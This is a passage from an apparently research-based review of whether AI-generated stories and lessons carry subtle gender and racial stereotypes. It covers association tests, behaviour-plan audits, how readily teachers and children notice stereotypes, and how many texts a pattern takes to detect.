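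Making models larger did not reduce subtle stereotypes. Bai and colleagues found stronger associations in larger models, and Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had less overt prejudice but more prejudice against the dialect. In Masoudian and colleagues' collection of generated stories, larger models also matched the gender stereotypes described by psychologists more closely. Larger models predict human writing better, presumably including the stereotypes in it.

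More recent work suggests that a model can suppress these associations if it has a chance to recognise them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the pairing test with models that could write out intermediate steps before answering. On the same scale, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons by default, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

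Reasoning helped most with well-known stereotypes, such as the links between Black people and guilt and between women and family. It made no clear difference for skin tone or weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many other meanings. It also had no reliable effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the verb "cause", which often appears with words like "damage", so it did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values the model learned in post-training, which would fit the idea that training works best on stereotypes that are easy to recognise. But they warn that the models may simply have become better at this test.

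### Seven tasks with different answers

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case that post-training hides stereotypes without removing them. The researchers, from the company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including gender, race, caste and accent. The prompts covered seven types of task, ranging from explicit to implicit. The score is the share of answered prompts on which a model made the stereotyped choice, and the researchers treat 0.5 as neutral.

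| Task | Kind | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | Explicit | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | Explicit | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Write a short comparison | Semi-explicit | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Fill in a blank with a group | Implicit | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | 0.15 | 0.25 |
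| Assign two people to two jobs | Implicit | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models avoid stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Their averages don't support this as a general rule, because four of the seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave more stereotyped answers on the explicit tasks. The largest gap they highlight, 0.43 points, also goes against their conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 for choosing who gets a role and 0.57 for completing sentences.

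The scores are also hard to compare. On the continuation task, a model that guessed at random would score about 0.33, because one of the three options is stereotyped. The job task tells the model to decide "based on common societal perceptions", which is close to asking for the stereotype. The study also doesn't include any model both before and after post-training, so it can't show what post-training changed. The table better supports the article's more modest claim that one test can't describe how biased a model is.

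Their findings on refusals fit the mechanism better. When a blank required linking a race to an insulting description, the models refused 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for a flattering one. For gender, the figures were 3.7 and 0.3 percent. Training that penalises insults but not compliments would produce this pattern and help benevolent stereotypes survive. Even so, the models usually filled in the insulting blanks, nearly always with the stereotyped group.

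Kumar and colleagues also suspect that developers concentrate on biases with well-known tests. Race and religion, which have seven and four published tests, had the lowest average scores. But gender, which has eight tests, scored 0.65, the same as bias about rich and poor countries, which has one.

### Whether the tests predict stories and lessons

The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes implicit bias in word associations, in generated text and in decisions. Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from associations and decisions, while the argument about children depends on generated text.

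Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4's association score rose from 0 to 1, the odds of a discriminatory decision became 2.68 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 73 percent. However, GPT-4 made the associations and then the decisions in the same prompt. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may give Julia the wedding workshop because that matches its earlier text, so the link could be weaker in separate conversations.

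The most relevant study, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), compared a standard measure of gender bias with three realistic tasks. The standard measure gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and checks whether a male or female word is more likely to come next. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short paragraphs for people learning English, and profiles of imaginary customers. All four tests used the same 40 occupations.

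Each task received three scores. Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, regardless of which is larger. Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share. Stereotype is the share of texts that match the usual gender for the job minus the share that don't. If a model made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, its neutrality score for those two jobs would be 1, the worst possible, but its skew would be 0.

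The researchers then ranked seven models on the standard measure and compared the ranking with those from the realistic tasks. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 again means identical rankings:

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

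The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. Choosing the model with the best standard score would be no better than choosing at random. The realistic tasks don't predict each other either. Across all nine models, the average correlation between bedtime stories and English exercises is only 0.06, so a model that writes balanced stories may still write lopsided exercises.

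With only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could exist without being detected. The models also came from only two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, both now old. Lum and colleagues also looked for a link within a single model by checking whether Llama 2 had the same stereotypes about the same jobs in both kinds of test, and they found no match.

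They tested the next word in a sentence, not word pairing, so their result doesn't directly refute Bai or Sun and their colleagues. But it means that anyone who wants to infer the content of stories from an association test needs to show that the inference is valid. Apsel and Jones say researchers still need to find out how scores on their test relate to real uses. For now, association tests can show that a stereotype remains in a model after post-training, but researchers have to examine the stories themselves to find out whether it reaches a child.

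### Whether developers caused the neutral animals and female lawyers

Some patterns in generated stories seem to come from post-training. For example, models often avoid giving animals a gender, and they make most lawyers women. Finkley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in some jobs that people associate with men, and suggest that efforts to avoid bias may be the reason. Chen and colleagues found female characters in roughly 65 to more than 80 percent of each model's stories about jobs, and leave open whether developers intended this.

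If post-training is responsible, it can change patterns across texts, and subtle stereotypes would remain mainly because nobody has tried to remove them. A developer who worries that too many doctors in stories are male can reward stories about female doctors, but probably few developers have counted the assertive words in stories for sons.

The animal prompts would suit comparing one model before and after post-training, as Sun and colleagues did with word pairs. A model without post-training follows instructions poorly, but it can continue a story that breaks off after "and then the bear said". If the bear is usually "he" before post-training and "it" afterwards, post-training caused the neutral wording. If the bear is "it" equally often in both versions, the wording comes from the original text or the model's design.

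Even a clear change wouldn't show that developers wanted it. Graders might have enjoyed stories about successful women, and training would have turned that small preference into a large majority. Evidence of intent would have to come from the developers, such as their instructions to graders or training examples written to balance the characters.

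## How teachers and children notice stereotypes

Teachers and children may still notice stereotypes that developers have left in a lesson. The third premise is that they notice subtle stereotypes less often than overt ones. This is almost true by definition, because a subtle cue is one that seems normal to an ordinary reader. To test the premise, researchers have to sort cues by some other feature, such as whether they flatter or insult, and then ask readers what they notice. Psychologists have long done this with statements about women, but mostly with adult readers and hardly ever with teaching materials.

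### Why praise seldom looks like prejudice

Barreto and Ellemers (2005), in *The burden of benevolent sexism*, told 235 men and women about the hostile or benevolent beliefs supposedly held by a group of men or a group of women. Participants liked the benevolent groups more and were less likely to see them as sexist. Their explanation is that people picture the typical sexist as unpleasant, so they fail to apply the label to someone likeable. The effect was largely independent of how the beliefs themselves made participants feel.

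People seem less lenient toward open statements about gender roles. In *Judgments of sexism*, by Swim, Mallett and colleagues, psychology students judged hostile beliefs and beliefs in traditional gender roles to be more sexist than benevolent ones. These results suggest that readers would object more readily to the bicycle exercise, which opens with a traditional role, than to the robotics exercise, which only shows a girl being kind.

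Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that benevolent sexism can make a man seem less sexist in other ways. In two experiments with 657 participants in total, men described as high in benevolent sexism seemed warmer, and therefore less hostile to women and more supportive of gender equality. In reality, benevolent and hostile sexism tend to go together.

The researchers also classified 248 posts from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where women report sexism they have experienced. Hostile sexism alone accounted for 71 percent of the posts and benevolent sexism for 3.2 percent. Benevolent sexism is probably not that rare. In a survey of 252 British women, some were asked about benevolent treatment, such as men offering to carry their bags because they were women, and others about hostile treatment. The first group recalled more such treatment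 over the past year but complained about it less. Women who didn't complain may still have thought the treatment was sexist and decided that it wasn't worth an argument.

*When Is Sexism Seen as Sexist?*, a 2026 thesis by Montesclaros, measured this more directly by asking 220 people in New Zealand to read six short scenes and rate each from 1 (not sexist) to 4 (very sexist). In one benevolent scene, Daniel takes a heavy backpack from Irene on a camping trip because it's "not right to make a woman do the heavy lifting". Participants rated the hostile scenes as the most sexist, followed by the benevolent scenes and then the neutral ones.

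So people did notice the benevolent scenes, though less strongly. But Daniel states his view of women, and each participant had to answer "Do you think this was sexist?" In the robotics exercise, no one says anything about girls in general, and the teacher isn't asked that question. Readers would therefore probably miss more in ordinary worksheets than in this survey.

Whether people notice sexism also depends on who seems responsible for it. Montesclaros cites a 1991 study in which people were eight times as likely to see an action as sexist when a man did it. In her own survey, participants rated hostile behaviour as more sexist when it came from a man. For benevolent behaviour, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it became significant after she adjusted for participants' gender and beliefs.

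Because no man or woman wrote a generated worksheet, a teacher might excuse an overtly stereotyped line as a glitch. If the results carry over, the lack of a human author should make less difference to how teachers respond to subtle cues. A teacher who has heard that chatbots are biased could instead be less forgiving, because they already suspect the chatbot before they start reading. None of these experiments compared stereotypes from a person with stereotypes from a machine.

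### What readers know and believe

Knowing about past prejudice may help people recognise it now. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter tested this idea with American college students, who judged whether statements about Black history were true or false and said how much racism they saw in particular incidents and in society. There were 199 European American and 74 African American students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. The European American students were worse at telling true statements from false ones and perceived less racism, and the difference in historical knowledge partly explained why the two groups perceived racism differently.

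Later results conflict. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* reports two replications in which Black and White Americans did not differ significantly in their knowledge of past racism, so knowledge could not explain why they perceived different amounts of racism today. *Ignoring history, denying racism* reproduced the original pattern among students at one racially diverse university. It is too early to expect a history course to make teachers better at checking worksheets for stereotypes.

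Beliefs about sexism are more clearly linked to noticing it. Swim and colleagues found that people with "modern sexist" beliefs, such as the belief that discrimination against women is largely over, were less likely to detect sexist language. They seemed not to consider such language sexist, so reading more slowly would not help them find more stereotypes.

In the New Zealand survey, people who agreed more with hostile statements about women rated both the hostile scenes (a correlation of −0.54) and the benevolent ones (−0.39) as less sexist, but rated the neutral scenes as slightly more sexist (0.25). They seem to have been worse at telling the scenes apart, since a general reluctance to call anything sexist should have lowered all three ratings.

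Some stereotypes are recognisable only to people who know the place or the subject. *HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a course for 370 secondary-school teachers, mostly from the area around Córdoba in Argentina. The teachers and 5,370 of their students produced a dataset of 45,416 sentences for testing language models. One of the students' sentences translates as "The Cuarteto Cordobés is for uneducated people". A reader in Madrid, even one who listens to this local style of dance music, would have no reason to suspect a stereotype in a story where only the school dropout likes it.

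The stereotypes also varied by school subject. Gender accounted for about a quarter of the labels in mathematics and in physics and chemistry. Physical appearance had its largest share in physical education and technology, about 13 percent in each. These differences partly reflect the lesson plans, which teachers designed around their own subjects, but they also suggest that a maths teacher and a sports teacher would look for different stereotypes in the same story.

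Even teachers from the same region disagreed about which stereotypes they recognised. In one exercise, each teacher wrote at least two sentences expressing a social bias, folded the sheet to hide them, and passed it to a neighbour, who did the same. When the sheet came back, its owner could see which stereotypes other teachers recognised. Ivetta and colleagues treat such disagreement as real variation between people, whereas creators of bias tests often treat it as error. If Ivetta and colleagues are right, the number of stereotypes a teacher misses depends partly on who decided what the stereotypes were.

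Chatbots may be a poor substitute for local knowledge. GPT-4o mini failed to recognise 36.6 percent of the Argentine sentences as stereotypes, compared with 22.0 percent of those in an older Spanish-language dataset. The other three models tested also did worse on the Argentine sentences. Some of these apparent failures may be correct answers, though, because the teachers wrote many sentences in contrasting pairs. In one example, someone asks a rich Argentine how it is possible that he has never been to jail, which does not reflect a common prejudice about the rich.

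### Whether training helps

Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues describe work by Becker and Swim in which women became better at recognising benevolent sexism after keeping a diary of sexist incidents in their own lives, and also after learning how common it is and what effects it has. According to PsyPost, awareness of such incidents was enough to change women's beliefs, but men also had to feel empathy for the women affected. If teachers are similar, a list of forbidden phrases might help some of them less than an account from a former pupil.

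A reminder may also help people notice stereotypes. Montesclaros cites research in which women were more likely to recognise sexist encounters after a prompt that made them more aware of their gender. The educators who rated the Scratch tutorials had a checklist and knew they were judging gender stereotypes. A teacher who generates a worksheet ten minutes before class has no such reminder and would probably notice less.

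The Argentine course was far more thorough than most training, with 36 hours of classes, about 10 hours of independent work and a classroom project. At the start and end of the course, the 245 teachers who completed it rated their agreement with five statements, including "AI systems have no opinions and cannot discriminate." At the start, most answers were near the middle of the scale. By the end, more than 60 percent of teachers disagreed with each statement.

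That is a substantial change in what the teachers believed about AI, but the test contained no lessons or stories to check. A teacher can learn that language models discriminate and still see nothing odd about Leo and Maya. The teachers were also volunteers, and many may already have been interested in technology and bias. The course shows that teachers can write thousands of stereotypes relevant to their classrooms, but writing down a stereotype they already have in mind is easier than noticing one in somebody else's pleasant story.

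MediaSmarts' *Resisting Stereotypes and Working for Change* cites British research in which nearly half of teachers said their professional training had not covered how to address gender stereotypes. A quarter said the training had reinforced these stereotypes.

Software might also make checking easier. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), educators in Hawai'i sketched tools for auditing AI output. They started from a teacher's task, such as planning a lesson, and the biases that worried that teacher. Such a tool could at least remind users to look for stereotypes, but researchers would need to test separately whether it helps them find any.

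### Teachers who had seen biased output

In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed employees of six educational software companies and 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer first asked the educators an open question about any worries they had, and raised bias later if they hadn't mentioned it.

The eighteenth educator interviewed was the first to bring up toxic or biased content unprompted, although nearly all the other problems in the study had come up within the first four interviews. When the interviewer asked directly, eight of the 23 educators expressed a higher level of concern about such content.

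At least four teachers had seen biased output themselves. Three described "Eurocentric" results, and one had seen negative stereotypes about Black children. Ten had noticed a hallucination, meaning a false or nonsensical statement by the model. More teachers may have noticed hallucinations because they were more common, or because they are easier to catch. A history teacher can look up a wrong date but can't look up which character in a story should have which role.

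*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) makes a similar point about support plans for students with special needs, which its researchers generated with Khanmigo, an educational AI tool. They argue that a trained expert should notice hallucinations more easily than differences in treatment by race, which are hard to detect in a single plan. They didn't test this by giving the plans to experts.

The educators responded to bias differently depending on whether they expected to see the output before their students did. Before assigning a task, one found that a tool would not generate content about people who weren't white, and added questions for the class to discuss why. Another who had seen biased output also felt able to turn it into a lesson. Two others limited their use of language models in class. One teacher worried about making similar mistakes but said that teachers could at least apologize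 for their own, while nobody could correct a program talking to a student alone.

All four reported cases sound fairly overt. A refusal to write about a whole group or a negative stereotype about Black children can stand out in one reading. None of the educators reported a subtle stereotype, such as a girl who is always kind. The third premise predicts this, but it would also happen if the tools rarely produced subtle stereotypes, and interviews can't show which explanation is correct. The educators were not a representative sample, and 14 of them had a positive opinion of language models.

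The software companies don't solve this problem for teachers. Most of those in the study relied on existing detectors for insults, threats, profanity and sexual or violent content. The companies distinguished such content from subtle stereotyping and were generally less sure how to handle the stereotyping, though two had instructed their models to avoid biased answers. A worksheet with subtle stereotypes can therefore pass these detectors and reach a teacher who assumes the company has checked it.

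### Trust, effort and polished writing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

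The effort needed to fix a subtle stereotype could matter a great deal to whether a teacher corrects it. Deleting "Boys are good with machines" from the bicycle exercise takes a second, but giving Maya a share of the engineering means rewriting the scene and perhaps the sum as well. A teacher who half notices the problem may leave it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research consistent with this, in which people seem to decide strategically whether to check AI output, depending partly on how hard the task is. Making them stop and think reduces their reliance on the AI, but they like the system less.

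*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes older experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They missed 55 percent of the events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice nearly every time. They did worse than people without the aid. The percentages don't apply to a teacher skimming many worksheets, because the tasks in the experiments had right answers and the aid's job was to raise alarms.

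People can also trust AI too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether tutors' praise was appropriate, with help from an AI system that was right about 80 percent of the time. In most conditions, participants with this help were right less often than the AI alone, and they rejected some good advice as well as accepting some bad advice. A teacher who distrusts AI might object to harmless details in a generated story that they would accept in a textbook.

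Polished writing could make stereotypes harder to notice, since a worksheet without spelling mistakes or clumsy sentences gives a teacher less reason to slow down. This is plausible, but apparently nobody has tested it for stereotypes. Textbooks are polished too, so even a strong effect would make stereotypes harder to notice in generated worksheets mainly by comparison with materials that teachers write in a hurry.

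### What children recognise

Primary-school children can recognise unfair treatment, especially if they have a reason to expect it. For *Children's Perceptions of Gender Discrimination*, Brown and Bigler (2004) read stories to 76 children aged five to ten. In each story, a teacher decided what happened to one boy and one girl. The researchers varied what the children heard about the teacher's past behaviour, which student was the target, and whether the teacher was a man or a woman.

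Older children were more likely than younger ones to give discrimination as the explanation when the teacher's past behaviour made it likely. Girls saw girls as victims more often than they saw boys as victims, while boys showed no such difference. Children with more egalitarian views about gender were more likely to perceive discrimination, as in the research with adults.

Age also seems to affect how children judge harm. According to a Disabled World report on research by the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and others, children over about seven or eight judged discrimination more harmful when it targeted a lower-status group, while younger children made no such distinction.

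Both findings concern someone who treats a person badly, but a subtle cue in a story usually involves no mistreatment. Nobody mistreats Maya, who is happy on the robotics team, and the exercise describes no history of unfairness. A nine-year-old who would object at once if a teacher let only boys use the robots could easily miss the cue in Maya's story.

Young children may also agree with the stereotype. Montesclaros cites a study of children aged five to eleven in which the younger ones generally agreed more with both hostile and benevolent statements about gender, although boys' benevolent attitudes didn't change with age. In another study, of children aged three to eleven, boys of all ages tended to believe that heroes should be boys. Adults who hold such beliefs are worse at recognising sexism. If the same is true of children, the younger ones, who hear the most bedtime stories, are among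 the least likely to notice stereotypes in them.

Lessons can make older children more critical. Fifty-four pupils aged 11 and 12 wrote their observations and opinions about a truck commercial before and after a school programme on gender and the media. Their second answers generally contained deeper analysis and stronger criticism. But they were writing about the same commercial again, just after the lessons, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from knowing what the teacher wanted. The study also doesn't show that they would notice a stereotype in a maths exercise they hadn't been asked to analyse.

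The students in the Argentine project were older still, with a median age of 16. After one to four lessons, they could state stereotypes such as "Women exercise to look better" and "Poor people pollute more". Most of these would be overt in a worksheet. Teenagers who can write such sentences can probably recognise them too, but this is little evidence of what a seven-year-old would notice in a story about a gentle princess.

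### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have asked the same readers to find stereotypes in both AI-generated and human-written learning materials under equal conditions, so the part of the third premise that matters most for choosing between the two is untested. The Scratch ratings come closest, but the two sets of tutorials were in different formats. No study seems to have planted a known number of stereotypes in lessons and counted how many of them teachers found.

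Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take 40 short exercises, half AI-generated and half from textbooks, and check that none contains an obvious stereotype. They would then add a stereotyped cue to half of each kind, with equal numbers of overt and subtle cues, and print all the exercises in the same format. Teachers would mark the exercises they wanted to change, without knowing which were AI-generated.

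Counting only the planted cues they found would be misleading, because a teacher who marked all 40 exercises would have a perfect score. Signal detection, the method behind the Black history test, avoids this by also counting false alarms, which here are marks on exercises without a planted cue. The usual score is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. Suppose one teacher marks 16 of the 20 exercises with a cue and 4 of the 20 without. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A colleague marks 18 with a cue and 12 without. He has found more of the stereotypes, but his d′ is only 1.03 because he is worse at telling the two kinds of exercise apart.

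If teachers scored lower on subtle cues than on overt ones, that would support the third premise for single texts. If the gap were the same in generated and textbook exercises, the source of the text would not explain why subtle cues are harder to notice. Telling only some teachers which exercises were generated would show whether knowing this makes them more or less careful.

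## Stereotypes that appear only when many texts are compared

An experiment that plants stereotyped cues in exercises can measure how well teachers spot those cues in single texts, but not whether they notice a pattern across texts. Noticing a pattern depends more on how many texts people compare than on how carefully they read.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

In August 2025, Common Sense Media published tests of AI tools that write behaviour intervention plans, which tell school staff how to respond to a student's disruptive behaviour. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the testers used tools from MagicSchool and Google to write plans for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names suggesting a white student and 50 times with names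 suggesting a Black student, split evenly between male and female names.

For Annie, Google's Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, along with consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it only advised defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours.

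Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, that the plans for students with Black-sounding names looked "pretty good" individually. He noticed differences only when he compared the whole sample with the plans for students with white-sounding names. Torney is a former teacher and was looking for bias, so a busy teacher with only one plan would be unlikely to notice it.

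In response, Google turned off a shortcut in Google Classroom for generating behaviour strategies, which it described as a precaution while it did more testing. Both Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the findings. MagicSchool added that it tells users not to enter students' names, which would remove this cue if teachers complied.

The published accounts don't include enough detail to tell who is right. They give examples and tendencies, but not how many plans contained each recommendation, and the companies' statements don't describe the companies' own tests. The samples, at 50 plans per group, are also small. If about half of all plans recommend de-escalation, the gap between two groups must be at least about 28 percentage points, such as 64 percent against 36, for a test of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A smaller difference could easily show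 up in one test and not in the next. The companies may also have used other names or wording, or a newer version of the model.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* gives actual counts for a different tool. In July 2024, Khanmigo wrote 69 different support plans for a child who was struggling in a third-grade maths class and good at sports. Apart from blank spaces, which were enough to make Khanmigo write a new plan, the prompts differed only in the child's race:

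| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |

Gaps this large would rarely occur by chance, even though these are the most striking of 16 comparisons. But every plan also recommended group activities, maths games with movement and rewards for good behaviour, so each would have looked reasonably complete. A teacher reading a Black student's plan might agree with the timers and routines and never think about one-to-one teaching. Even if she noticed it was missing, she couldn't tell from that plan alone that a stereotype was involved, because about a fifth of the White students' plans left it out too.

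These gaps may differ in size in ordinary use, because the test entered the child's race in the field for a disability. Teachers wouldn't normally do that, and it may have made the model more likely to treat race as relevant.

### How many texts it takes

The number of texts someone needs to compare depends mostly on the size of the difference. In Muthukumarana and colleagues' bedtime stories, agency words appeared 34.88 times per 1,000 words for sons and 32.14 times for daughters. A standard formula gives the number of stories needed of each kind:

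n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance for sons + variance for daughters) / (difference between the averages)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

The variance measures how much the count changes from story to story. The simplest assumption is a Poisson model, in which each agency word turns up independently and at a constant rate. The variance then equals the average. For 150-word stories, the calculation has three steps:

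1. The average number of agency words is 0.15 × 34.88 = 5.23 for sons and 0.15 × 32.14 = 4.82 for daughters, a difference of 0.41.
2. The two variances add up to 5.23 + 4.82 = 10.05.
3. The number of stories is 7.85 × 10.05 / 0.41², or about 470 of each kind.

A parent who read one story a night to a son and another to a daughter would need more than 15 months to collect the stories, and would then need to count the agency words in each.

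Real stories vary more than the Poisson model assumes. A story about a quest may have many agency words and one about a sleepy rabbit hardly any. Chatbots also differ in how often they use these words. In stories for daughters, the rate ranged from 16.88 per 1,000 words for one chatbot to 45.55 for another, or from about 2.5 to 6.8 agency words in a 150-word story. Mixing stories from several chatbots therefore adds variation unrelated to the child's gender.

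The number of stories needed is proportional to the variance, so doubling the variance would raise the number to about 930 of each kind. Muthukumarana and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing stories from the same model with the same narrator and country. Their reported margin of error for agency still implies a variance roughly a quarter higher than the Poisson model predicts, which would raise the number to nearly 600.

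Small differences can also change direction from one batch to the next. GPT-4.1 used agency words only about 0.9 percent more often for sons, a difference that would take about 35,000 stories of each kind to detect by the same formula. The researchers generated five batches, each with up to 420 stories for sons and 420 for daughters. Sons got more agency words in some batches and daughters in others. Daughters got more communion words in all five batches, and that difference would take only about 360 stories of each kind to detect.

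Missing characters are much easier to detect. In the survey that Finkley and colleagues used as a human baseline, 13.4 percent of the animal characters were female. If a model matched that rate, each story would have an 86.6 percent chance of having no female animal. The chance of 21 such stories in a row would be 0.866²¹, or 4.9 percent. So 21 stories without one would be fairly good evidence that the model writes about female animals less often than people do.

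A batch of 21 stories would still miss many skewed models. Only 2.2 percent of the animals in the models' stories were female, but at that rate, 37 percent of batches would include at least one female animal and so pass. A better test is to collect 34 stories and fail the model if they include no more than one female animal. A model that matched the human rate would fail this test 4.7 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 2.2 percent would fail 83 percent of the time.

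The roles in the robotics exercise would be about as easy to check. If a model assigns the repair to a boy three times as often as to a girl, a teacher who checks 30 worksheets would have an 80 percent probability of finding a split too uneven to be explained by chance.

| Pattern | Texts needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|
| Boys do the repair three times as often as girls | 30 |
| 2.2% of animals are female instead of 13.4% | 34 |
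| Sociability words are 14% rarer for sons | 120 of each kind |
| Agency words are 8.5% more common for sons | 470 of each kind |
| Agency words are 0.9% more common for sons | 35,000 of each kind |

The last three rows use the Poisson model, so the real numbers would be higher. All five rows assume that the texts are independent, but two nearly identical stories from a chatbot do not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

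Some patterns across texts are therefore easier to find than others. A teacher with a folder of worksheets could find out who does the repairs if she thought to count, but she has almost no chance of noticing an 8.5 percent difference in vocabulary.

### Checklists

A checklist helps readers notice faint cues but is less useful for finding patterns across texts, because most people apply it to one text at a time. The checklist that Graßl and colleagues wrote for Scratch tutorials includes the statement that female characters solve problems and lead. Maya does neither in the robotics exercise, so a strict reader could mark the exercise down. But in a balanced collection where girls and boys took turns at leading, the same reader would also mark down about half the texts.

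The same statement works better as a question about a whole folder, such as how many of the 40 exercises show a girl solving the problem. Common Sense Media advises schools to develop rubrics for AI-generated content and to review everything before using it. These steps should catch some overt cues, but Torney's experience suggests that they will miss a pattern if teachers review each text separately.

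### Swapping a name or gender

A swap test compares the answers to matched prompts. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) ran one at OpenAI using the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, about 1.1 million different prompts for 66 kinds of task. They generated answers as if the user had a different name. They suspected that names might cause biases that no single user would detect.

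A chatbot's answers to the same prompt usually differ, so swapping the name once proves little. It might suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John today and do the opposite tomorrow. The researchers therefore used another model to check each pair of answers for harmful stereotypes, then subtracted the cases that reversed the usual stereotype. For ordinary prompts, the resulting rate for gender was below 0.1 percent in every model. Requests for stories had the highest rates, above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 percent for the newer models.

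Some differences were too small for a reader to notice in a few stories and emerged only across thousands of conversations. When GPT-4o mini wrote stories, the judging model rated the one for the user with a female name as more emotional in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

Swap tests can be very sensitive to wording. One user had asked ChatGPT for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Its choice varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans or medical care differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect after they corrected for the number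 of tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants affected the results about as much as changing the names did. Given this sensitivity, it isn't surprising that Common Sense Media and the companies got different results.

A swap also can't detect a stereotype that appears in both versions. If all the engineers are men in both Leo's stories and Maya's, changing the child's name won't reveal the pattern. It also doesn't show how a chatbot responds to differences in the way people write, a limit Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.

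### Counting roles in a batch

Counting can find stereotypes that a swap misses, because it doesn't require a second version of a text. Someone generates or collects a batch of texts and records who appears and what they do. Pencil and paper are enough for a small batch, and software can be accurate enough for large ones. Finkley and colleagues checked their software against 200 stories they had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels.

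Pronoun counts capture only part of how a story portrays gender. The pronoun "she" shows that a bear is female, but not whether she leads the expedition or packs the lunch. The software would also miss a bear that the story calls somebody's wife but never "she".

The standard also affects how many texts need to be counted. If half of the animals with a gender should be female, five males in a row would already be suspicious, because that would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

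### Automated association tests

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) measures whether a text links groups of people with different qualities. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In CEAT, a word's embedding depends on the sentences around the word, while older tests give each word a single embedding.

For a set of worksheets, a researcher might choose boys' names, girls' names, repair words and comfort words. For each name, the test calculates

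association = average similarity to repair words − average similarity to comfort words

The test then subtracts the girls' average from the boys' average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the names vary. If the boys' average is 0.10, the girls' is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.12, the result is 0.5, which counts as a medium effect. Finally, it combines the results from many passages and gives less weight to the noisier ones.

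*Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines AI-generated lessons for training tutors. One lesson profiles successful students from different countries. It associates Li Wei, from China, with precision and discipline; Sarah Thompson, from the United States, with independence and creativity; and Michael Jensen, from Germany, with practical and technical skill. Each description is complimentary, and the stereotypes are easier to see when the profiles are compared.

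CEAT normally requires people to choose the words, so the researchers had GPT-4o extract them from the text. The scores from these automatic lists had a correlation of 0.993 with the scores from lists people made. But this figure comes from only four texts, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.70. It also shows only that the two kinds of list gave similar scores, not that a high score identifies a text readers would consider stereotyped.

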